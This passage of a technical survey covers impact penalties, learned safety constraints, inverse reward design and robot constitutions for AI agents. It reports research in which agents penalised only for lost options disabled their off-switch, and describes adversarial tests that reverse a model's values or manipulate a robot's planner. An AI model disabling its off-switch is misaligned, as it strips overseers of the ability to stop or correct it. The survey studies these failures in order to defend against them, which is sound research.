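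AUP did better in the same environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it, then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

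On the easiest creation task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent without a penalty. This rose to 63% when there were more green cells to disturb and about 75% in the removal task. With random growth, it was 39%, and the AUP agent also earned 11% more reward. The agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the removal task and the crowded creation task, but it earned less reward there and usually none with random growth.

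Turner and colleagues also varied AUP's final weight. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. They tested each agent on its training levels, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. Even so, AUP's worst setting for any number of levels caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty. The agents were small by current standards, so these results are now mainly historical. A larger network might complete more of each task, but it would have the same incentive to destroy new growth if its baseline were the starting state.

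### A synthesis and a spill

Making a chemical is an irreversible change that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues consider a similar case in which a robot must break eggs to make an omelette. They rely on the reward to separate intended changes from unintended ones. The reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from driving through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

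This works in the omelette example because breaking a vase is a large change for a small gain. In a laboratory, a harmful change may be small. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a synthesis and loses 1 point for the extra minute it takes to pour carefully. Pouring quickly spills 2 millilitres of a toxic solvent. AUP uses four auxiliary goals: making other products from reagent A, making others from reagent B, having clean glassware and having a clear bench. Doing nothing leaves the value of each goal at 5.

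- The synthesis uses up most of both reagents and some glassware, leaving 1, 1, 4 and 5. The penalty before weighting is $9/4=2.25$.
- The spill wastes a little of reagent A and wets the bench. It lowers the first value by 0.1 and the last by 0.3, which adds only $0.4/4=0.1$.

The robot pours carefully only if $0.1w$ exceeds 1, so the weight $w$ must be above 10. But a careful synthesis earns $9-2.25w$, which is negative for any weight above 4. So no weight produces a careful synthesis, and the robot either spills the solvent or refuses the order.

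The designer could add a fifth goal, such as being able to work at the bench without breathing harmful vapour. If the spill lowers the value for that goal from 5 to 1, the penalty for the spill is $4.4/5=0.88$, while the penalty for the synthesis falls to $9/5=1.8$. Any weight between about 1.1 and 5 now works. But the designer had to think of toxic vapour, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. One such goal does cover many solvents, much as a limit on toxic gas covers many pairs of reagents.

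Alternatively, the designer could change the baseline from doing nothing to carrying out the approved procedure carefully. The synthesis then incurs no penalty, the spill still does, and a weight above 10 does no harm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for the car, with following the road as the baseline, but note that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. A laboratory that already has a written procedure for each order could use that, but a robot that plans new reactions would have no procedure to compare with.

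Reversibility can also mislead when the harm is to a person. If the robot releases chlorine, the ventilation may clear the room within an hour, after which the robot can again reach every state of the bench and the flasks. The injury to the chemist's lungs may be permanent, but the measure can't register it unless the state includes the chemist's health.

### Good changes that can't be undone

The main objection to preserving reversibility is that it rules out good actions along with bad ones. Eating dinner and throwing away spoiled milk are both irreversible. A strict constraint to keep the starting state reachable would forbid an agent from making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because breaking the eggs can't be undone.

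Proponents have answered much of this criticism. A penalty, unlike a constraint, still allows an irreversible change when the reward is large enough. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids penalising it for what other people do. Relative reachability still penalises the agent after its first irreversible step, because each further irreversible step makes more states unreachable.

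These replies work when the reward identifies the good changes, but they don't help much if the task is vague. A robot told to tidy the kitchen might throw away spoiled milk or the only copy of a letter. Both actions are irreversible, and a count of lost states wouldn't necessarily rank the letter as the greater loss. Krakovna also accepts that some effects may matter even if they leave future options unchanged.

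Another difficulty is that AUP penalises increases in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as decreases. A robot that repairs a dishwasher is penalised because the repair makes several goals easier to achieve. Penalising only decreases would fix this, but then a robot could disable its off-switch without a penalty, since staying switched on also makes goals easier to achieve. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues using the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when penalised only for decreases, but not when penalised for any change. For a robot that people may need to correct, a penalty on repairs seems the smaller problem, because the designer can raise the reward for repairing things.

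### One weight, adjusted during use

A single impact penalty has one weight instead of one for each hazard, which avoids most of the tuning described for long lists. But the right weight depends on the environment, the task and the auxiliary goals, and in the synthesis example no weight was right. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of the original AUP: it has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the weight for a desired level of safety, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

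Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several separate evaluators and penalises an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. It then adjusts the weight after every step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the highest average harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a violation with a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.01, so one violation in ten steps leaves the weight unchanged. The update resembles that of a Lagrange multiplier, but it continues while the agent is in use.

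They tested it in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games labelled for ethical violations such as stealing and deception. A language model chose the actions, and five instances of a smaller model scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The figures for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps, and a violation is counted only if another available action would have avoided it.

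| Target rate | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. The environment is much richer than a gridworld, and the designer sets an acceptable rate instead of guessing a weight. The guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless, which is true of a robot standing in an empty hallway but not of a driver who lets go of the wheel. The guarantee also applies to a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

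Updating the penalty weight requires a measurement of harm. In these games, a language model provided it by checking for the specific kinds of violation defined in the benchmark. A household robot could adjust its penalty weight in the same way only if someone first decided what counts as damage and installed sensors to detect it.

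## Learning constraints from people and past tasks

Most people could show a robot how to carry a cup through their home without damaging anything, but few could list everything that counts as damage. A designer can use what these people know through a *learned constraint*, which is a cost function or set of forbidden states that a program infers from demonstrations, people's comparisons or past failures.

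### Inferring a constraint from a detour

A person who walks around a rug takes longer to reach the door than one who walks across it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* treats a sacrifice like this as evidence that something forbids the shorter way. The method takes the task reward as known and has four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, which at first forbids nothing.
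2. Compare the states that this policy visits with those that the demonstrator visits.
3. Adjust the constraint so that it assigns a higher cost to the states that only the policy visits.
4. Repeat until the policy is as safe as the demonstrator under any constraint the program could choose.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the third step as training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart.

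Suppose a room is a three-by-three grid, and a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes. It has to get from the middle cell on the left side to the middle cell on the right. The straight route takes two steps and crosses the centre cell, where there is a rug. A person demonstrating the task instead walks along the top row, which takes four steps. Her route loses 2 more points than the straight one, so the centre cell is probably forbidden.

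But she also stayed out of the three bottom cells. A route along the bottom row would also have taken four steps, so she may have avoided it for a reason or just happened to choose the top. Each of those three cells could be forbidden or allowed, so $2^3=8$ different constraints fit what she did.

A second task can settle which of the eight constraints is correct. The demonstrator must now go from the bottom left corner to the bottom right corner, and she walks straight along the bottom row. All three bottom cells must therefore be safe, which leaves only the constraint that forbids just the centre. If she had gone around the top instead, taking six steps rather than two, the bottom middle cell would almost certainly be forbidden.

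We can also calculate how well each constraint explains the demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common model in which the probability that a demonstrator takes a route is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the route's total reward. The table counts only routes that never visit a cell twice.

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the first demonstration | Probability of both |
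|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 5% |
| Centre | 50% | 49% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 100% | 0% |

After the first demonstration alone, the constraints that make the demonstration most probable are the ones that forbid too much, because they leave the demonstrator no other route. An algorithm that only maximises this probability will tend to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't touch. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that the usual aim is therefore to find the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. Searching every combination is intractable, so algorithms can add one constraint at a time.

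In the example, forbidding the centre makes the first demonstration about seven times as probable, while also forbidding the bottom middle cell only doubles the probability. A designer could forbid a new cell only if doing so at least triples the probability. However, if the demonstrator makes the same trip five times and always takes the top row out of habit, forbidding the bottom middle cell makes the five trips together $2^5=32$ times as probable. More demonstrations of the same task can therefore make the mistake worse.

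Constraints are much easier to infer when the reward is known. Without it, a program has to infer what the person wants as well as what she avoids, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. But the known reward has to be correct. If the demonstrator walked along the top row only to look out of the window, the algorithm will still wrongly infer that the rug is forbidden.

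### Ten tasks in one maze

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of learning one constraint that several tasks share. In its example, a self-driving car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks. For $K$ tasks with known rewards, the program looks for the cost function $c$ that maximises

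$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_k^{E})\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the robot learns for task $k$ and $\pi_k^{E}$ is the demonstrator's. It considers only cost functions under which every demonstrator is safe. In the grid, the second demonstration would stop it from forbidding the bottom row.

The first experiments used single tasks with a simulated four-legged "ant", which had to obey a speed limit in one task and stay on one side of a line in the other. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for the speed limit and 0.000 for the line, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for the experimenters' adaptation of the 2018 method. The program was given the relevant quantity, speed or position, so it only had to find the numbers. When the experimenters added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the program no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the robot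 was still as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

The harder test used a maze with ten goals, each with two possible starting points. The ant robot could pass through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for every step inside one. The program learned nonexistent walls when it was given demonstrations for only one goal, and these walls would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the robot matched the demonstrators' reward and safety.

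This experiment is good evidence that varied tasks remove ambiguity, but it doesn't test the conjecture that constraints transfer to new tasks, because the program learned from demonstrations of all ten tasks. Also, the demonstrators were policies trained with the true constraint, which are more consistent than people.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the number of demonstrated tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible constraints. A grid of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible sets of forbidden cells. Doubling the grid to 200 cells squares this number but only about doubles the tasks needed for a given accuracy, so the requirement doesn't grow exponentially with the list of hazards. The guarantee covers only the average over tasks, so the robot may still be unsafe on an unusual one. To learn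 the constraint exactly for every combination of state and action, the program would need at least as many different demonstrations as there are combinations, each from a task in which the constraint reduced the demonstrator's reward.

### Testing the shortcuts in a model

In the first step of the basic method, the robot tries out policies while its constraint is still incomplete, so in a real home it would cross the rug before learning that it shouldn't. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by running the trials in a model of how the robot moves, learned from safe demonstrations. The program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and uses the model to predict the reward, including an estimate of what the robot could get afterwards.

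If the changed version earns more, it must break the constraint somewhere, because the demonstrator is assumed to do as well as possible within the constraint and would otherwise have chosen it. In the grid, the straight route loses 2 points and the demonstrated route loses 4, so the straight route must contain a forbidden cell. This comparison doesn't show which step is unsafe, so the program raises the average estimated cost of the whole stretch.

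The argument fails when the demonstrator is imperfect. Suppose a chemist always waits five minutes before sealing a tube because she is writing up her notes. Sealing it immediately would save time, so the program infers that doing so is forbidden. It can't distinguish a delay for note-taking from one required to let gas escape.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true ones in four simulated mazes. They divided the area marked unsafe by both by the area marked unsafe by at least one. This ratio averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also had access to data from possibly unsafe policies. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest estimated cost as unsafe, so the comparison tests whether a method finds the right positions but not whether it can estimate how many positions are unsafe.

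A robot that planned its route with the learned constraint spent between 4% and 9% of its time in truly unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Some of that unsafe time came from cutting corners, since a robot given the true constraint still spent up to 6% of its time there. On five simulated robots with more complicated bodies, violations fell by 35% to 97%. The ant robot broke its constraint in 2.8 steps out of 1,000 instead of 87.5, and a one-legged hopper in 17.6 instead of 110.6. All five robots still broke their constraints sometimes.

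### Learning from failures in an earlier task

Falls and dropped objects are easy to detect after they happen, but describing every movement that leads to one is much harder. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, argue that safety specifications may have to be learned because manual ones "cannot scale" in messy, open-world environments. In their method, a robot first practises where failure is acceptable, such as in a simulator. A *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of a future failure, is trained on this practice and then used to restrict the robot's actions in a new task.

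The critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ is 1 if the robot has already failed. Otherwise, it is

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. A failure therefore raises the estimates for the steps that led to it, and the designer only has to supply a signal for the failure itself. In the new task, the robot considers several actions and rules out those with an estimate above a threshold. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

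The critic has to learn from a policy that already uses this filter. If it learned from unsafe early exploration, it would rate a safe action as dangerous because an unsafe one usually followed.

The discount factor $\gamma$ brings back the problem of delayed harm. With a factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 29 steps has an estimate of $0.9^{29}$, or about 0.047, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the filter allows it. If the failure is already inevitable by the time the estimate exceeds the threshold, as with the tube that bursts long after the robot seals it, the filter acts too late.

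Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by going around. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning. It took the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and went around with a threshold of 0.05. In another, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as a robot without the critic.

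The last task was to turn a cube in a robotic hand. Srinivasan and colleagues' robot dropped the cube least often, but it was sometimes too cautious to turn it properly, and an unrestricted robot did the task better. This is a drawback of reusing a critic, because some movements that were risky in the easier practice task may be necessary in the harder one.

These tests show that a critic can carry over to a faster walk or a larger turn, but the kind of failure stayed the same in each test. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the practice covered every state and action the robot will meet later. A household robot's critic trained on dropped cups might recognise a bad grip on a bowl, but it would have no basis for judging whether to put the bowl on a hot stove.

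### Asking people which run was safer

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge it. A program can show someone recordings of two runs and ask which was safer. The standard way to learn from such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each run an estimated cost $C$ and predicts the answer from the difference:

$$P(\text{run 1 is judged safer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}}$$

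In recent work, people also label each run as safe or unsafe, and the program estimates a cost below 0 for safe runs and above 0 for unsafe ones.

The answers show which run is worse but give little information about how much worse. If the costs differ by 5, the model predicts the answer with 99.3% probability. If they differ by 50, the probability is practically 100%, so the answers are of little use for telling a bad accident from a catastrophe. This matters because the size of the worst accidents affects whether the agent stays within a budget on average cost.

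Suppose 90 out of 100 runs have a cost of 10 and the other ten have a cost of 200. The average cost is 29, which is over a budget of 20. A model that estimates the ten bad runs at 60 would still rank every pair correctly, but its average would be 15, so the robot would appear to be within budget.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, identify this as a general problem. In many tasks, a few runs have very high costs because one accident leads to another. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle may be more likely to hit others. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce symmetrically distributed cost estimates, which understate the average cost. To raise the estimates for unsafe runs, they add a *dead zone* above the limit, which requires these runs to have an estimated cost above some positive number $\delta$ rather than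 just above 0.

They compared the two versions on simulated navigation tasks with known true costs:

| Task | Budget | True cost, standard model | True cost, with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The rewards were slightly lower with the dead zone. Another method, which learns from short segments of runs, was far too cautious. Its robot had a cost of only 8.2 in the first task but earned a quarter of the reward.

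A dead zone of size $\delta = 1$ worked well, while 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the robot overcautious. The program also had to collect new labels while the robot was learning. With labels from older recordings only, the true cost in the first task was 22.7, because the robot had started to behave in ways that the recordings didn't contain.

The method usefully corrects for accidents that people have seen and labelled, but it pushes every unsafe run up by the same rule, however severe the accident. Li and colleagues also assume that people never contradict themselves or make mistakes.

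Rare harms may not appear in the recordings. If a harm occurs in one out of 1,000 runs, a set of 500 comparisons, each between two different runs, has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. For severe harms, a designer would need to stage or simulate accidents and add them to the comparisons.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In the methods so far, the hazard has to leave some trace in the data. *Inverse reward design* deals with hazards that were absent when the designer wrote the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward shows only what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. The robot should therefore consider which other rewards she could have meant. Their model assumes that she is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment where she tests it:

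$$P(\text{written reward}\mid\text{true reward})\propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is the true reward that the robot would earn in the test environment by following the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one.

Suppose a designer tests the household robot in a home without any freshly varnished floors, and the reward she writes has no term for varnish. The true value of crossing a metre of fresh varnish might be +10, 0 or −10 points, and the robot initially treats these as equally likely. All three values lead to the same behaviour in the test home, so the written reward is no evidence for one over another, and each keeps a probability of one third.

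In a new home, the shortest route crosses three metres of varnish, and the detour loses the robot 1 point. The average value of the varnish is zero, so a robot that plans with the average ignores its uncertainty and takes the short route. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −30 for the short route and −1 for the detour, and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this worst-case rule and others, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

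Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, which the written reward did not cover. In the more realistic version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, none of which was a label for lava. The cautious robot still entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

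This is the clearest result here on a hazard missing from the data, but the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases.

The method has a more serious gap for the laboratory robot. As tested, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of separate features. If the designer's tests included acid in one order and bleach in another, both features are familiar, so the robot has no reason to be cautious about the two together. The designer could add a feature for every pair of reagents, but the robot would then avoid each of the 1,225 pairs that the tests didn't include, much as if it had a list of permitted pairs.

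### Which hazards the examples cover

A robot can learn from demonstrations that mixing acid and bleach is dangerous, even if no one has written the rule down. Suppose a chemist always rinses a flask that has held bleach before adding acid, but doesn't bother when it has held salt water. Rinsing takes two minutes, so a robot that optimized only the task reward would skip it. The robot can therefore infer from the chemist's behavior a constraint against combining acid with bleach.

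This works because the task gave her a reason to skip the rinse. If a demonstrator never has to give up reward to avoid a hazard, the robot's policy avoids it too, so comparing the two provides no information about the hazard. The robot may then run into the hazard as soon as a new task makes doing so worthwhile.

Suppose each demonstration presents the chemist with one tempting pair of reagents, chosen at random from the 1,225. After 500 demonstrations, about 41 of the 61 dangerous pairs would never have come up. If the program instead describes the reagents by their 12 reactivity groups, it has only 78 combinations to learn. If each combination is equally likely to come up, 500 demonstrations would almost certainly include nearly all of them. How the designer chooses to describe the reagents can therefore matter more than the number of demonstrations.

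The designer could also choose the tasks deliberately and give the chemist one for each of the 78 combinations. That would be far quicker, but someone would first have to draw up the chart of combinations, and the chemist could fill in most of its cells faster than demonstrating them.

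## Stating safety rules in ordinary language

A chemist can write "rinse a flask that has held bleach before adding acid" much faster than she could demonstrate it. But the sentence has no effect until some component turns it into a number or a decision that changes what the robot does. Designers have four main ways to do this. A trained *interpreter* can translate the sentence into a cost. A *vision–language model*, a network trained on images and text together, can score how well a camera image matches the sentence. A language model that plans the robot's actions can receive the sentence in its *prompt*, its input text. A *grader*, often another language model, can compare the agent's behaviour with the sentence during training and adjust the reward.

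### Translating a sentence into a cost

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) built an early test of the interpreter, HazardWorld, from a grid game and a simulated robot. In each episode, the agent receives a rule in English. Some rules limit how often it may enter a place, others set a minimum distance, and others apply only after something else has happened, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". Crowdworkers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot.

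The grid agent sees the seven-by-seven area around it. The interpreter uses this view and the sentence to produce a *mask*, a table of the same size with a 1 wherever it finds what the rule forbids and a 0 elsewhere. It also outputs the number of visits the rule allows. If a rule permits five steps on lava, the mask should mark the lava and the number should be 5. The interpreter has a memory for the rule about grass and water, so it marks the water only after the agent has walked on grass.

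In the first stage of training, a random policy acts in the environment while the simulator reports every violation, and the interpreter learns to predict these violations. In the second stage, the agent learns the task using the interpreter's predictions as costs. Yang and colleagues found that if both are trained at once, the agent may learn from inaccurate costs.

The tests used the 20% of sentences kept out of training and changed the rewards. In the grid, for example, a key that had earned 3 points now lost 3. The agent could practise the new task but no longer received the true costs. It earned more reward with fewer violations than the comparison agents in every grid test and most of the robot tests. At best, it earned 11 times as much reward and reduced violations by a factor of 1.8.

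This comes closer than the earlier experiments to testing Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a prohibition can carry over to a new task. But the new tasks differed little from the old ones, and the test sentences were rewordings of constraints from training. Someone had to program the cost for every kind of rule to train the interpreter, so a user could reword "keep off the lava" but could not introduce a hazard that the designer had never programmed.

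Yang and colleagues combined several rules by adding their masks together, without retraining the agent. This works for a list of forbidden places, but a sum of masks cannot express a rule with an exception, such as "stay out of the bathroom unless someone calls for help".

### Rules about pairs of objects

Large language models are trained on text that describes far more hazards than any designer would program. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of common-sense rules that are hard to list exhaustively: a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a wine glass must stay upright and a knife should not point at a person. A model can probably identify holding an open cup of water above a laptop as dangerous, even if nobody has written a rule against it.

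Considering only the objects around the robot could greatly reduce the work of listing hazards. With 100 household objects and five relations between them, a designer would have to consider 49,500 cases. When a robot is holding a cup in a room with nine other objects, only $9 \times 5 = 45$ of those cases apply.

Each answer then has to become a limit on movement. Suppose the laptop fits inside a circle with a radius of 0.2 metres, the cup has a radius of 0.04 metres, and the designer allows another 0.1 metres for splashes. If $D$ is the horizontal distance between their centres, the rule becomes

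$$D - 0.34 \ge 0 \quad\text{whenever the cup is higher than the laptop}$$

The forbidden region is a column that rises from the laptop to the ceiling. Ordinary collision avoidance would only stop the cup from touching the laptop. An action filter can enforce the rule in the same way as the temperature limit on the tank, by slowing the cup as it approaches the column:

$$\frac{dD}{dt}\ge -\gamma\,(D-0.34)$$

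With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the cup may approach at up to 16 centimetres per second when it is half a metre away, and must stop at 34 centimetres. The wine glass needs a limit on its tilt, and the knife needs a limit on the angle between the blade and the direction of the nearest person. An engineer writes one formula for each kind of relation, and the language model selects the objects it applies to.

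If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, it will give 990 wrong answers across the full set of 49,500. Many of these would only make the robot overcautious, but some would permit a hazard, and only checking would show which. The model also depends on what the robot can recognise. If the camera system labels a beaker of clear acid as a glass of water, the model's answer will apply to water instead of acid. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues said that work on connecting such judgements to a robot's low-level controllers was still in its early stages.

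### Scoring camera images

An agent usually receives a collision cost at impact, when it is too late to brake, but a camera image might show the danger earlier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this with CLIP, a 2021 vision–language model that measures how similar an image is to a sentence. The designer writes a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and CLIP gives each image a score between 0 and 1.

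Tetteh and Fleming used these scores in two ways. Images that matched descriptions of good driving earned the agent a small bonus at each step. The scores for descriptions of bad driving went into the update of the Lagrange multiplier, which depended on

$$(J_c-d)+0.01\,(\bar c-0.5)$$

where $J_c$ is the average cost, $d$ is the budget and $\bar c$ is the average score for bad driving. In their racing simulator, $\bar c$ was 0.624, so the second term was about 0.001, while the first was typically around 15. The descriptions of crashes therefore had almost no effect on training. Even a perfect crash detector could not have given a warning in this way, because the update averages its scores over 20,000 steps and discards their timing.

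So any effect on behaviour had to come mainly from the bonus. The table shows how often an episode ended in what Tetteh and Fleming call a catastrophe, meaning a total cost above 100 when the budget was 25.

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Driving, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 13.2% | 12.7% |

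In the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the training with the same settings, the rate differed by 8.2 points. Some of the improvement may have come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

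In the easy setting, catastrophes rose by 18.7 points, and all three training runs with CLIP did worse than their counterparts. Tetteh and Fleming have not identified the cause. A designer who tested only the hard setting would have concluded that the method was safe in lighter traffic.

One experiment tested whether CLIP scores could warn of collisions in the racing simulator. It compared scores from the last 1 to 40 steps before a collision with scores from other moments. A useful warning score would be higher before a collision more than half the time. Every score and time span tested was higher only 14.9% to 49.7% of the time, so the scores tended to be lower before a crash. This is strong evidence against using CLIP as an early warning in that simulator. It is weaker evidence against newer models that process video, since a single image does not show how fast a car is approaching a wall.

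Tetteh and Fleming left CLIP unchanged and trained a separate driving policy. They contrast this with SafeVLA, a 2025 method that applies constrained learning to a *vision–language–action model*, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. Constrained training therefore changes the same network that processes the instructions. SafeVLA still needs a cost defined for each hazard, so it has the same problem with omitted hazards as any other constrained training.

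### Robot constitutions

If a language model plans the robot's actions, the designer can put the rules in its prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call a list of such rules a *constitution*. A second model can use the same list to check each instruction before the robot carries it out. In one of their examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The checking model reports a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove first. The designer can change a rule by editing the text, without retraining.

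Sermanet and colleagues generated their rules from photos of ordinary homes and offices. A vision–language model suggests a dangerous addition to each photo, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the unsafe ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

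They also used 338,265 injury reports from American hospitals to write test questions, but the robot constitutions they generated contain only rules drawn from the images. Some of these constitutions still improved answers about injuries, which suggests that the rules cover more than the scenes they came from.

The process produces many overlapping rules, so a program goes through them and keeps a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it does not create an ethical conflict. The remaining rules can still be too rigid. For example, a rule against ever injuring a human being would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision. To fix such rules, *automatic amendment* uses a language model to invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrite the rule to handle it, and repeat the process.

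Five rounds of amendment raised the *alignment rate* of a constitution with 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. This rate measures how often a model's judgement of an instruction matches human judgement, without a robot carrying out the instruction. The model reads the constitution, a description of the situation and sometimes an image, then decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. Its answer is correct if people labelled a forbidden instruction undesirable or a permitted one acceptable.

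The two figures are also averages of two tests. In the normal test, the model just answers the question. In the *adversary* test, the prompt reverses the model's ideas of good and bad but requires it to obey the constitution, so correct answers have to come from the written rules. Amending the rules raised the normal rate from 79.1% to 86.7% and the adversary rate from 58.4% to 74.6%. Without any constitution, the same model scored 83.6% in the normal test, so the original 32 rules made its judgements worse and the amended rules made them about three points better. This comparison is approximate, because a model without a constitution has to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction is undesirable.

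Amendment did not always help. Ten rounds lowered the average for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules the benchmark is named after, from 75.1% to 67.7%, with most of the loss in the adversary test. One plausible reason is that each exception gives an adversarial model another way to justify breaking the rule. Designers should therefore test each amended version.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a model given a constitution could block commands from a planner that an attacker had manipulated. The model checked seven dangerous driving commands, such as one to hit a pedestrian, and blocked all seven under each of several constitutions. With suitable prompting, it also blocked all seven without a constitution. But a checker that blocked every command would have done equally well, and one that caught only 65% of dangerous commands would still have about a 5%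 chance of catching all seven.

### Does a longer list work better?

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, ranging from one sentence to hundreds of rules. All the results below come from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Rules | Characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Good person", amended once | 2 | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
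| Asimov's Three Laws | 3 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Rules from images | 32 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same, amended five times | 32 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| Rules from images | 128 | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same, amended ten times | 128 | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Random selection of generated rules | 704 | 49,126 | 85.1% | 74.1% |

In the normal test, length made little difference. The list of 704 rules scored the same as the Three Laws, and a two-rule constitution scored highest. Small differences mean little because the benchmark has only 1,140 human labels. Even if every label counted equally, a score of around 85% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The best of 339 constitutions also likely leads partly by luck.

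In the adversary test, longer constitutions tended to do better. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because longer lists are more specific. A model can apply a rule against leaving a fenced area without judging what is good, so reversing its values has little effect on that rule, whereas how it applies "Be a good person" depends entirely on those values.

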